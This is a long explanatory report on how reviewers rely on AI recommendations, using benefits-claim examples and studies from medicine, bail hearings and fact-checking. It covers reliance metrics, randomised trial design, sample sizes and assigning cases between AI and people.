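When people do worse than the AI's displayed accuracy, overconfidence may not be the reason. In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles. They chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their choice each time. The screen showed the AI's accuracy as about 76%. The students were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

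Confidence did seem to discourage them from switching to the AI's answer, since they switched less often the surer they were of their first answer.

But the 76% was a poor guide to these puzzles. It combined two models, one right on about 88% of test puzzles and the other on 10 of 16, or 62.5%. The students saw the two models' answers in separate halves of the experiment, and each half ended early once a student and the model had disagreed four times. The results imply that the AI was right in only about 52% of the 206 disagreements analysed. The students were right in 50% of them after seeing the AI's answer, so accepting that answer every time would have gained them about two percentage points. An office should check what its reviewers would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer when they disagreed with it before concluding that they are overconfident.

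### Estimating both sides on each case

A reviewer may be better than the AI on one kind of claim and worse on another. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on every case. The task was again to use five facts about someone, such as age, occupation and years of education, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000.

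For the AI, they used its confidence, having chosen cases on which that confidence matched its accuracy. Estimating a person's chances took more work. Each participant judged 20 cases alone, and software turned those decisions into a set of if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For each new case, the software found the ten most similar past cases with known answers and applied the participant's rules to them. It then calculated:

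estimated chance of being right = average over the ten cases of [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × 50%]

Here *c* is 1 if the participant's rules give the right answer on the past case and 0 if they don't. The weight *w* is 2/(2 + *d*), where *d* measures how different the past case is from the new one. Suppose the rules are right on eight of the ten cases. If those cases are identical to the new one, *w* is 1 and the estimate is 80%. If *d* is 2 for every case, *w* is one-half and the estimate falls to 65%. Less similar cases move the estimate closer to 50%, much as shrinkage moves a rate based on a small count towards the overall rate.

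In a trial with 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with people's actual accuracy (0.48). When only the person or only the AI was right, the method identified which one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule that trusted the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

The main experiment had 289 participants in five groups, and the AI alone was right on 70% of the cases:

| Group | What participants saw | Final accuracy |
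|---|---|---|
| Human only | No AI | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | The AI's answer and both sides' estimated chances | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | The AI's answer at once if the AI had the better chance, otherwise only after they had answered | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | The AI's explanation every time, but its answer only if the AI had the better chance | 75.4% |

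Direct display is the version closest to putting a reviewer's record beside the AI's. It beat AI confidence by almost four points, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078). Only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than AI confidence.

The improvement came mainly from cases the AI got wrong. People who saw both estimates accepted about as much of the AI's right advice and less of its wrong advice, although the difference for wrong advice also fell just short of significance. They benefited most clearly when the AI was confident but wrong, doing significantly better than people who saw only its confidence. One participant said they saw that their own estimate was higher than the AI's and took this as confirmation of their opinion.

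Of the 59 people in the direct-display group, 19 said they followed whichever had the higher estimate, themselves or the AI. Another 15 ignored the estimates, and 14 doubted that software could judge their ability. Five became less sure of themselves when their own estimate was low.

A benefits office couldn't simply copy this method. Rules built from 20 decisions may work when each case consists of five facts about a person, but a claim file contains letters and conflicting accounts, and Ma and colleagues caution that their approach may not suit text. Their participants were also laypeople with little at stake. Ma and colleagues warn that overestimating a doctor's accuracy could give the doctor false confidence in a diagnosis, while underestimating a person's accuracy could persuade them to drop a correct judgement.

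### Measuring one reviewer

An office could count a reviewer's past results instead of modelling the reviewer, but one person makes too few overrides for a precise estimate. If ten reviewers share the 1,000 claims in the running example, each makes about 15 overrides, and checking one in three gives five results per reviewer. A reviewer who was right on two of those five could have a true override precision from about 12% to 77%. Even with 50 checked overrides, 20 of them right, the range is 28% to 54%.

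Differences between colleagues' records would be mostly noise. If 20 equally skilled reviewers were each right on 40% of their overrides, and 50 overrides were checked for each, the highest score would typically be about 53% and the lowest about 27%. Splitting the figures by case type would add more noise, because each figure would be based on fewer cases.

The reviewer's accuracy without the AI also can't be measured from everyday decisions, because the reviewer has already seen the AI's recommendation. If the AI is 90% accurate, a reviewer who accepted every recommendation would appear to be 90% accurate too. The office would need claims that the reviewer judged before seeing the recommendation.

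One way to measure reviewers' accuracy is to have them all judge the same 100 old claims, whose right answers are already known from blind re-review. For a reviewer who is right on 80, the margin of error is about eight points. The office can also compare each reviewer's judgements with the AI's saved recommendations. With the usual figures, the two would disagree on about 26 claims. If the reviewer was right on eight of those, the true share of disagreements in which they are right could still be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. This is enough to correct a reviewer who thinks they are right in most disagreements, but not to advise them on contested resignations in particular.

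A personal accuracy figure that is too low may also take longer to correct than one that is too high. A reviewer who has had bad luck and sees "your overrides are right 20% of the time" may stop overriding, which leaves the office with few new overrides to check. A reviewer with a lucky record will keep overriding, and the new results will soon bring the figure down.

### Surveillance

Managers can also use reviewers' personal records to rank them. Reviewers who expect this may override only when they are certain. If wrongly refusing a worker is three times as bad as wrongly paying one, as in the earlier example, overriding a refusal is worthwhile even with a 31% chance of being right. But a reviewer who consistently overrides at those odds will be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A manager who rewards high override precision would therefore penalize overrides that the office should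 want.

The effect could also be the opposite, since in the experiment described earlier, people who worried about their image followed the AI less often. None of the experiments in this section involved a manager who could see the results, so they provide little evidence of how employees would behave. An office could reduce the risk by showing each reviewer's record only to that reviewer and giving managers pooled figures.

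### Willingness to disagree

The most serious objection is that reviewers who see how often they are wrong may stop challenging the AI. The students who completed the calibration exercise did better overall but corrected fewer of the equation's mistakes. An office that keeps reviewers to catch errors might not want to improve overall accuracy if they catch fewer of them.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial on 249 participants that was meant to correct their view of their own ability and reveal the AI's mistakes. People who overestimated themselves had tended to reject too much of the AI's advice, and the tutorial helped them rely on it more appropriately. But it could make reliance less appropriate among people who underestimated themselves.

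The income-prediction experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that showing people their own accuracy beside the AI's need not suppress disagreement. Participants accepted wrong advice less often, probably because the display sometimes showed that they were more likely than the AI to be right. An office would need to encourage reviewers in the same way wherever their record supports it. Suppose reviewers are right on 78% of contested resignations and the AI on 72%. If the screen mentioned reviewers' accuracy only on layoffs, where the AI is stronger, reviewers would learn to defer to the AI everywhere.

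Reviewers' own accuracy figures probably belong in training, where they can judge old claims in private, work through the results and ask about the mistakes. The override screen can then show the record of past disagreements with the AI pooled across all reviewers, which covers far more cases. Some reviewers will still believe they are better than their colleagues, but those who did the training exercise will have seen their own results.

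## Testing whether overrides got better

An office has to measure the overrides themselves to judge whether the display works. Suppose that without the display, reviewers override 100 of the 1,000 claims (fewer than in the earlier example) and are right on 31 of them. With the display, they override 60 and are right on 24. The AI is right on 900 claims in both cases.

| | Without display | With display |
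|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 60 |
| Overrides that correct an AI error | 31 | 24 |
| Overrides of a right recommendation | 69 | 36 |
| Right decisions | 862 (86.2%) | 888 (88.8%) |
| Override precision | 31% | 40% |
| Error catch rate | 31% | 24% |
| Relative AI reliance | 62% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 39% | 30% |

Override precision and the error catch rate both start from the number of good overrides, but divide it by different totals:

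override precision = overrides that correct an AI error / all overrides

error catch rate = overrides that correct an AI error / all wrong recommendations

For the last two rows, the office must also know what reviewers thought before they saw the recommendation:

relative AI reliance = claims on which the reviewer switched to the AI's right answer / claims on which the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right

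relative self-reliance = claims on which the reviewer kept their own right answer / claims on which the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong

Raees and Papangelis trace these two measures to 2023 work by Schemmer and colleagues. The table's percentages are based on the 260 disagreements in the earlier example, where the AI was right on 180 and reviewers were right on 80. Without the display, reviewers gave up 111 of their 180 wrong first answers (62%) and kept 31 of their 80 right ones (39%).

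Each measure can mislead if an office uses it alone. A reviewer who makes one override a year and gets it right has 100% precision. One who overrides everything catches every AI error, and one who accepts everything has perfect relative AI reliance. Relative self-reliance leaves out the 20 claims on which the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake, while the error catch rate includes them.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report overall accuracy, which can also hide a drop in the number of AI errors that reviewers catch. In the table, overall accuracy rises by 2.6 points even though reviewers catch seven fewer errors. It also stays below the 90% that the AI would score alone. The display prevents 33 wrong overrides but also seven correct ones, so it is worth having unless a missed AI error is more than 4.7 times (33/7) as harmful as a wrong override.

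Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also moved in opposite directions in a real experiment. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to the AI's right answers more often than people whose explanations only listed features, but they kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation.

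### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

If an AI is usually right, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, work this out for people who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and people accept a share *A* of its recommendations, then:

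expected accuracy = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A*

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who accepts 90% of its recommendations at random will be right 82% of the time. A reviewer who accepts 94% at random will be right 85.2% of the time.

The reviewers in the table don't override at random, so a fairer test starts from the overrides they already make. If they dropped 40 of their 100 overrides at random, they would keep about 19 good ones and 41 bad ones, and the office would make 877 right decisions. So of the 26 extra right decisions with the display, about 15 come from overriding less and 11 from dropping more bad overrides than they would have at random. An office can do the same calculation with its own results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a more formal way to measure separately the losses from relying on an AI too much or too little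 and from failing to tell cases apart.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show that the same gain in accuracy can come from opposite changes in behaviour. They imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half its recommendations at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. One kind of explanation leads people to accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them correct. Another leads them to accept 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct too. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

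Reviewers who override too often will be less accurate than the AI, even if they catch all of its errors. If an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 claims, reviewers who override more than 200 of them will correct at most 100 errors and introduce more than 100 new ones.

The paper proposes a single score for the quality of reliance, based on where people's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for the number of recommendations they accept. For the benefits office, this score equals override precision, which rose from 31% to 40%, because reviewers don't override more often than the AI is wrong. If they made 150 overrides, as in the earlier example, the score would equal the error catch rate instead. Either way, the office would still have to report the other measure separately.

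*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports two cases in which accuracy rose but people did not get better at correcting wrong advice. Written explanations raised accuracy, the share of decisions in which people accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points on one version of the screen and 3.8 on another. But people corrected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. Splitting the advice by type of input also raised accuracy, but it measurably reduced how often people corrected wrong advice.

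### Two groups of doctors with the same precision

Two studies of doctors show how much override precision can hide. Neither displayed a track record.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 eardrum images, then diagnose the same images three months later with an AI's answer on the screen. The main choice was between chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid in the middle ear, and neither. Two specialists had labelled the images independently, and the researchers kept only images on which both specialists agreed.

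The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379 (96%). They rejected it in 104 and were right in 33 (32%).

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists scored both breasts on 15 mammograms for signs of cancer. The researchers made up the AI's suggestions so that 8 of the 30 were wrong. When radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, they were right 30% of the time.

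| | Eardrum images | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 73% |
| Doctors with the AI | 90% | 64% |
| Override precision | 32% | 30% |
| Error catch rate | at least 51% | 28% |
| Relative AI reliance | about 85% | not measured |
| Relative self-reliance | about 70% | not measured |

(The last three figures for eardrum images come from the study's totals, which don't pin them down exactly.)

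The two groups have almost the same precision, but the clinicians reviewing ear images were much better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The ear AI was wrong on only 5% of images, so a precision of 32% is far above what clinicians would achieve by rejecting answers at random. The mammogram suggestions were wrong 27% of the time, so a precision of 30% is hardly better than chance. Because precision depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, an office comparing it across case types or model versions needs to account for differences in the AI's error rate.

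Even the ear clinicians would have done better by accepting every AI answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they gave up most of their wrong first diagnoses and kept most of their right ones. But the AI was right in about eight disagreements for each one in which it was wrong, so their bad overrides outnumbered their good ones even though they overrode only a small share of its correct answers.

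The pooled figure also combines groups of clinicians whose results differed. Senior residents were right in 14 of the 30 cases where they rejected the AI's answer and professors in 11 of 26, but junior residents were right in only 8 of 48.

Both studies have limits that a trial of the display should avoid. All the ear clinicians worked without the AI first, so some of their improvement may come from practice or remembering the images. In 33 assessments, a clinician's first answer matched the AI's correct one, but three months later the clinician gave a wrong answer even though the AI's was on the screen. Yi and colleagues think this reflects ordinary variation in people's readings. Counting those cases as overrides would lower precision to about a quarter. In the mammogram study, radiologists had to click to see the AI's suggestion and didn't do so in 16% of tasks, so some of their disagreements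 with it were not overrides.

### A randomised trial with a judge

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is a good model for testing a display on real decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied bail hearings, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or requires cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to rate their risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

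The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. They analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial that ran from mid-2017 to 2019, according to Imai's lecture slides of the same name (2025).

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 24.5% of cases where the judge had. Without the randomised comparison group, the researchers would have known that the judge overrode about a quarter of recommendations, but not that seeing them reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points.

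More agreement with the AI doesn't mean better decisions. The researchers couldn't count unnecessary bail decisions in either group because of the selective-labels problem described earlier, but they could work out the difference between the two counts.

Because the groups were random, each should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. The judge either releases such a person or requires bail unnecessarily. If the share released without incident is one percentage point higher in one group, the share given unnecessary bail must be one point lower. Imai's slides give the counts for new crimes:

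| | Judge did not see recommendation | Judge saw recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

With the recommendation, releases followed by a new crime were 1.1 percentage points lower and unnecessary bail decisions were 0.7 points lower. Mistakes were 1.7 points lower overall (the figures are rounded), but the margin of error is about seven points either way, so these raw counts don't show a significant improvement. The paper's own estimates, which adjust for differences between cases, don't show one either.

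In the paper's 2024 draft, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed overrides separately. When the system recommended cash bail, for example, a correct override meant releasing someone who then committed no offence. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge made correct overrides. The researchers conclude that the judge does not necessarily override the system correctly.

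The system alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, mainly by requiring bail unnecessarily. An office that measured the trial's success by how often the judge agreed with the system would still have counted the 5.6-point increase as progress.

The draft also shows how to report results when people disagree about how bad different mistakes are. The researchers tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 for how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a release that goes wrong. The evidence favoured the judge over the system at ratios of 1.63 and above for missed court dates, and 0.35 and above for violent crime. It did not favour the system at any ratio. A benefits office could likewise report, for example, that its display is worthwhile up to a ratio of 4.7, and let managers, reviewers and claimants argue about whether the true ratio is higher.

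The study's main weakness is that all the decisions came from one judge (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Another judge might have used the recommendations better or worse.

### Who should see the display

The bail trial varied whether the judge saw the recommendation. To test whether showing the system's past accuracy on similar cases improves overrides, an office should show every reviewer the recommendation and vary only whether they see that accuracy when they try to override it.

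Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised by case, which works only if what the judge sees in one case doesn't affect the next. They used first arrests to make this assumption more likely to hold. It is unlikely to hold when reviewers see a track record. A reviewer who reads in the morning that the AI is right on 72% of contested resignations will remember it in the afternoon, when a similar claim falls in the group without the display. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the trial would underestimate the display's effect.

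It is therefore better to randomise by reviewer, so that half the staff never see the display during the trial. The two halves should work on similar claims and preferably sit in different teams, since teammates could tell each other what the display shows. If the office has few reviewers, it could show each one the record for a random half of the case types. It could then compare each reviewer's overrides with and without the record, but reviewers might infer something from the blank screens.

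The office also needs reviewers' first judgements to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. It should collect them just before the recommendation appears, not months earlier as in the ear study. A random sample of claims from both groups is enough. The office should analyse this sample separately in case judging first changes how reviewers respond.

### How many claims a trial needs

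Wrong recommendations are rare when the AI is good, so a trial can be large and still contain few of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the changes in the first table, an office would need roughly this many claims in each group:

| Measure | Change | Claims per group |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 86.2% to 88.8% | 2,500 |
| Override precision | 31% to 40% | 6,000 |
| Error catch rate | 31% to 24% | 6,300 |

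If the office planned its trial around overall accuracy, each group would have only about 250 wrong recommendations. The trial would probably detect the rise in accuracy, but it would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the fall in the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. The office could easily announce that the display works without noticing that reviewers now miss more of the AI's mistakes.

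These numbers are right only if every claim is independent, but some reviewers catch more errors than others. With independent claims, detecting the change in the error catch rate takes about 630 wrong recommendations per group, or 32 each for 20 reviewers. If differences between reviewers account for 5% of the variation in whether they catch an error, the office needs 1 + (32 − 1) × 0.05, or about 2.5, times as many wrong recommendations, which means 51 reviewers per group instead of 20. Giving the same 20 reviewers more claims would help much less.

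Few benefits offices can assign 102 reviewers to a trial. A smaller office could run a joint trial with others that use the same AI, or accept that it can detect only large changes.

### Planting known errors

An office can test reviewers on more wrong recommendations by mixing in closed claims that the AI is known to have got wrong. Adding 50 of these to every 1,000 live claims would raise the number of wrong recommendations from 100 to 150 and lower the AI's accuracy on the claims reviewers see from 90% to about 86%. Adding many more could make the displayed accuracy misleading. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues chose a 27% error rate to get enough wrong suggestions without destroying radiologists' trust, but reviewers who saw that many errors alongside a displayed accuracy of 90% might rightly stop believing the figure.

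The planted claims should contain mistakes the AI really made, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. The claims must also be closed already, so that no claimant is affected, and the office should never alter the recommendation on a live claim. Staff should know that some claims are tests but not which ones.

Planted errors also reduce the work of finding the right answers. To measure the error catch rate on live claims, the office would have to re-check accepted recommendations, which make up most of its work, but it already knows the right answers for planted errors. For override precision, it needs to re-check only the overrides, about 960 across both groups if each handles 6,000 claims. It should mix accepted claims into the files for blind re-review so that the checkers can't assume every file is an override. It should also leave planted claims out of the precision figure,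 because the extra AI errors would make overrides look better than they are.

### How long to run it

The trial must also test whether reviewers stop reading the display once it is familiar. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measure reliance one decision at a time, and few track how it changes over time. The trial should therefore last several months and compare its first half with its second. With about 630 wrong recommendations per group, each half has about 315, which gives a margin of error of at least five points on the error catch rate. Monthly figures would be too noisy to show a gradual decline.

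The office should keep the same version of the AI throughout the test if it can. If the AI improves halfway through, there will be fewer errors to correct, so overrides will become less precise even if reviewers choose them just as well.

At the end of the test, the office could turn the display off for a random half of the reviewers who had it. If those reviewers return to their old pattern of overrides and the other half don't, the display was still having an effect. If nothing changes, the reviewers may have learned the figures or stopped reading them. Comparing them with the group that never had the display helps distinguish these cases, because only reviewers who learned the figures should still override differently from that group.

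## Using the record to assign cases instead of showing it

An office that knows how often the AI is right on each type of case could use that record to assign claims. The AI would decide the types it is good at and reviewers would take the rest, so nobody would have to weigh an accuracy percentage against their own reading of a file. This option is a strong argument against showing reviewers the record, because people in the experiments so far often scored lower than they would have by accepting every AI answer.

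In the running example, the AI is right on 720 of 750 layoff claims (96%) and 180 of 250 contested resignation claims (72%). Suppose reviewers working without it would be right on 605 of the layoff claims (81%) and 195 of the resignation claims (78%). If the AI decides the layoff claims and reviewers decide the resignation claims, the office makes 915 correct decisions. The AI alone would make 900, and reviewers who see every recommendation but no track record make 870. Reviewers would also read 250 claims instead of 1,000.

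The gain depends on how accurately reviewers decide the claims they receive. In the earlier example, reviewers who saw the AI's recommendation made 90 overrides on contested resignations, 50 of them wrong, and ended with 170 right decisions. If they got 170 right here, the total would be 890, and the office would do better to leave every claim to the AI. Before assigning claims, the office has to measure reviewers' accuracy under the conditions in which they will work.

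### Automating the cases the AI handles best

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out the best division of labour for fact-checking and then tests it. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The researchers sorted the model's raw scores into 200 bands and counted the true statements in each. The probability participants saw was therefore a kind of track record in which the AI's own score defined the case type.

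In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with this probability in view. Let *V*(*x*) be the share they got right when the screen showed a probability *x* that the statement was true. Simply following the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule for automating a case is then:

let the AI decide if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide those statements and give people the rest, about 45% of the total, with the AI's probability shown.

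The researchers assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which let them predict the results of untried policies from this one curve. They then tested five policies on new participants, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the probability shown | 72.3% |
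| AI | 73.3% |
| AI on clear cases, people on the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI on clear cases, people on the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between the AI and people scored 2.6 points higher than showing people the probability every time, and 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. Showing the probability on the cases left to people added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. This weakens the case for a display, because the AI's information helped most on cases the AI could have decided by itself. But where people must decide every case, showing the probability added 3.5 points, and a version with just three levels did as well as the exact probability.

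People fell short of the AI on clear cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would have added 0.1. The radiologists described earlier instead gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This explanation is a guess from two experiments on very different tasks, but if it is right, an AI's track record addresses the mistake that professionals make.

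Assigning some cases to people may add little when the AI is more accurate. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. They predict that the AI alone would be right on 86.4% of statements, and that the best division of cases between the AI and people would raise this to 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of them. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's probability, they predict accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model as they did to the old one. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers, so involving people may help even less than predicted.

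### A second person for disagreements

Another method uses the AI as an independent judge instead of an adviser. A person and the AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

In the simulations described earlier, Berger and colleagues found that the tie-breaker beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall. When the AI also explained its answers, the tie-breaker was still better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all from a task on which people alone were barely better than chance.

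The gain comes from cases the AI gets right. On those, the tie-breaker method was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice, but on cases the AI got wrong it was about 12 points less accurate. In the benefits example with independent errors, the reviewer and the AI agree on 740 claims, 720 of them correctly. The other 260 could turn out like this:

| Who settles the disagreements | Right when the AI is right (180) | Right when the AI is wrong (80) | Right decisions in all |
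|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, after seeing the advice, at the study's rates | 61 | 64 | 845 |
| Second reviewer, at the study's rates | 128 | 38 | 886 |
| Second reviewer, right 80% of the time on every claim | 144 | 64 | 928 |

At the rates in the datasets, a tie-breaker would add about 40 right decisions but lower the error catch rate from 64% to 38%, and the total would still be below the AI's 900. Those rates come from people whose first judgements were right only about 69% of the time, so trained reviewers might do better. The last row shows what the office could gain if the claims that are hard for the AI were no harder than any others for the second reviewer. An office can test whether this is true of its own reviewers by having two people judge the same old claims without the AI.

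The method also needs more staff time, because someone has to break ties, which arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A strong tie-breaker raised accuracy well above what AI advice achieved, while a weak one made the method less accurate than advice. Senior staff are the obvious choice for this role, as they would see only the disputed claims.

Breast screening has used something similar for years. Eisemann and colleagues describe the German system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist working with AI was no worse at finding cancers than two radiologists.

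### Advice only when it is likely to help

An office could also keep the reviewer in charge of every claim but show the AI's recommendation on only some of them. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online participants, who each predicted how likely 50 defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. For each defendant, the participant made a prediction first. A second model, trained on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment, then showed the algorithm's risk estimate only if it predicted that the estimate would be more accurate than the participant's.

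Each prediction scored 1 minus the difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so a prediction of 30% for someone who kept to the terms scored 0.7.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 |
| Every time | 0.578 |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.578 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.622 |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.653 |

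The second model chose correctly 74% of the time and showed the estimate in 37% of cases. Participants then scored slightly higher than the algorithm alone (about 0.60), although the algorithm did better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. The result in the last row can't be achieved in practice because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

Participants also followed the advice more closely when they saw it less often. They adopted the estimate exactly in 73.5% of the cases where the second model showed it, compared with 30.5% when they saw it every time. Better timing can't be the whole reason, since the rate was 68.3% when the estimate appeared at random. An override display also appears only in some cases, but the reviewer's disagreement triggers it, whether or not the accuracy figure is likely to help.

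Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on who receives the advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it twice. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's answer on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice. Among those who rated their own expertise highest, the rate was 53% with the selective AI and 38% with the constant one. Among everyone else it was 68% and 73%, a difference too small to be significant. Benefits reviewers probably consider themselves experts, so they may accept more advice from an AI that sometimes withholds it. But the advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether people would also accept more bad advice.

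Withholding a recommendation can also mislead reviewers. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. On conditions where the AI was liable to be wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. When they instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them, they were right 55% of the time. Unnecessary treatments returned to the rate seen without AI, but clinicians failed to give 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI.

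The researchers suspect that some clinicians took the lack of an AI answer to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Noti and Chen's method also changed the balance of errors. When a predicted risk above 30% counted as high, participants using the method raised fewer false alarms but missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, while participants who always saw the estimate missed 42%. An office that hides the AI's answer on case types where the AI is weak should therefore check separately whether wrongful refusals and wrongful payments rise.

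Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, give a general rule for when to show a person extra information:

value of showing it = error rate without it − error rate with it

The best policy is to show the information wherever this value is positive, starting with the highest values if there is a limit on how often it can appear. An office could apply this rule to the track record. In the example, reviewers without a display make mistakes on 32% of contested resignations and about 7% of layoffs. If the display lowered the first figure to 27% in a trial and left the second unchanged, the office should show it only on resignations.

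In two experiments, letting such a policy choose when to show an AI's prediction worked as well as or better than letting people choose. People may have followed the prediction less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it, which would be a reason not to open the display automatically.

### Sending people the AI's weak case types

Assigning the AI's weak case types to reviewers assumes that reviewers are better at them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows that this assumption can fail. On 952 test questions, the model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of a few online participants was right 49.9% of the time. The best of several rules for sending questions to people when the model's confidence was low reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, which the study was far too small to distinguish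 from chance.

Even a perfect rule for assigning questions could have raised accuracy only about nine points above the model's own, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, since it was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. Assigning these questions to people alone would therefore have lowered accuracy by about nine points. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. As described earlier, they gained little on the questions the model got wrong.

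A low AI accuracy figure may therefore mean only that the cases are hard. Contested resignations should go to reviewers if reviewers do better on them, which can't be determined from the AI's 72% accuracy alone. The participants in this study were not experts, and benefits officials should have a larger advantage over the AI, particularly if they can telephone witnesses. There were also exceptions, such as a deception test on which people noticed attempts at manipulation while the model noticed technical threats, and their accuracy was about the same.

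An office can also respond to difficult cases by adding people instead of removing the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial, software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, so a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The software also supported the radiologists' reading. The trial covered 105,915 women. The review of screening research mentioned above reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading work by 44.2% without significantly more false positives. It is unknown how much of this came from the assignment and how much from the support.

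### What automatic assignment gives up

The law may require a person to be in charge. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, so an office that let the AI decide layoffs outright would have to explain how anyone could do that. Tie-breaking is less of a problem because at least one person independently reached every final answer. However, the first reviewer loses the chance to persuade anyone, so an office should let that reviewer attach reasons for the second to read.

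Assignment also happens before anyone has looked for information outside the file, for instance by calling a former supervisor. A reviewer who is shown the AI's record can still make that call, though seeing the record may discourage it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that more informative advice can make final decisions worse, because people cut back on investigating before the advice is accurate enough to replace it. This risk seems greatest for case types on which the AI is moderately accurate, such as contested resignations (72%).

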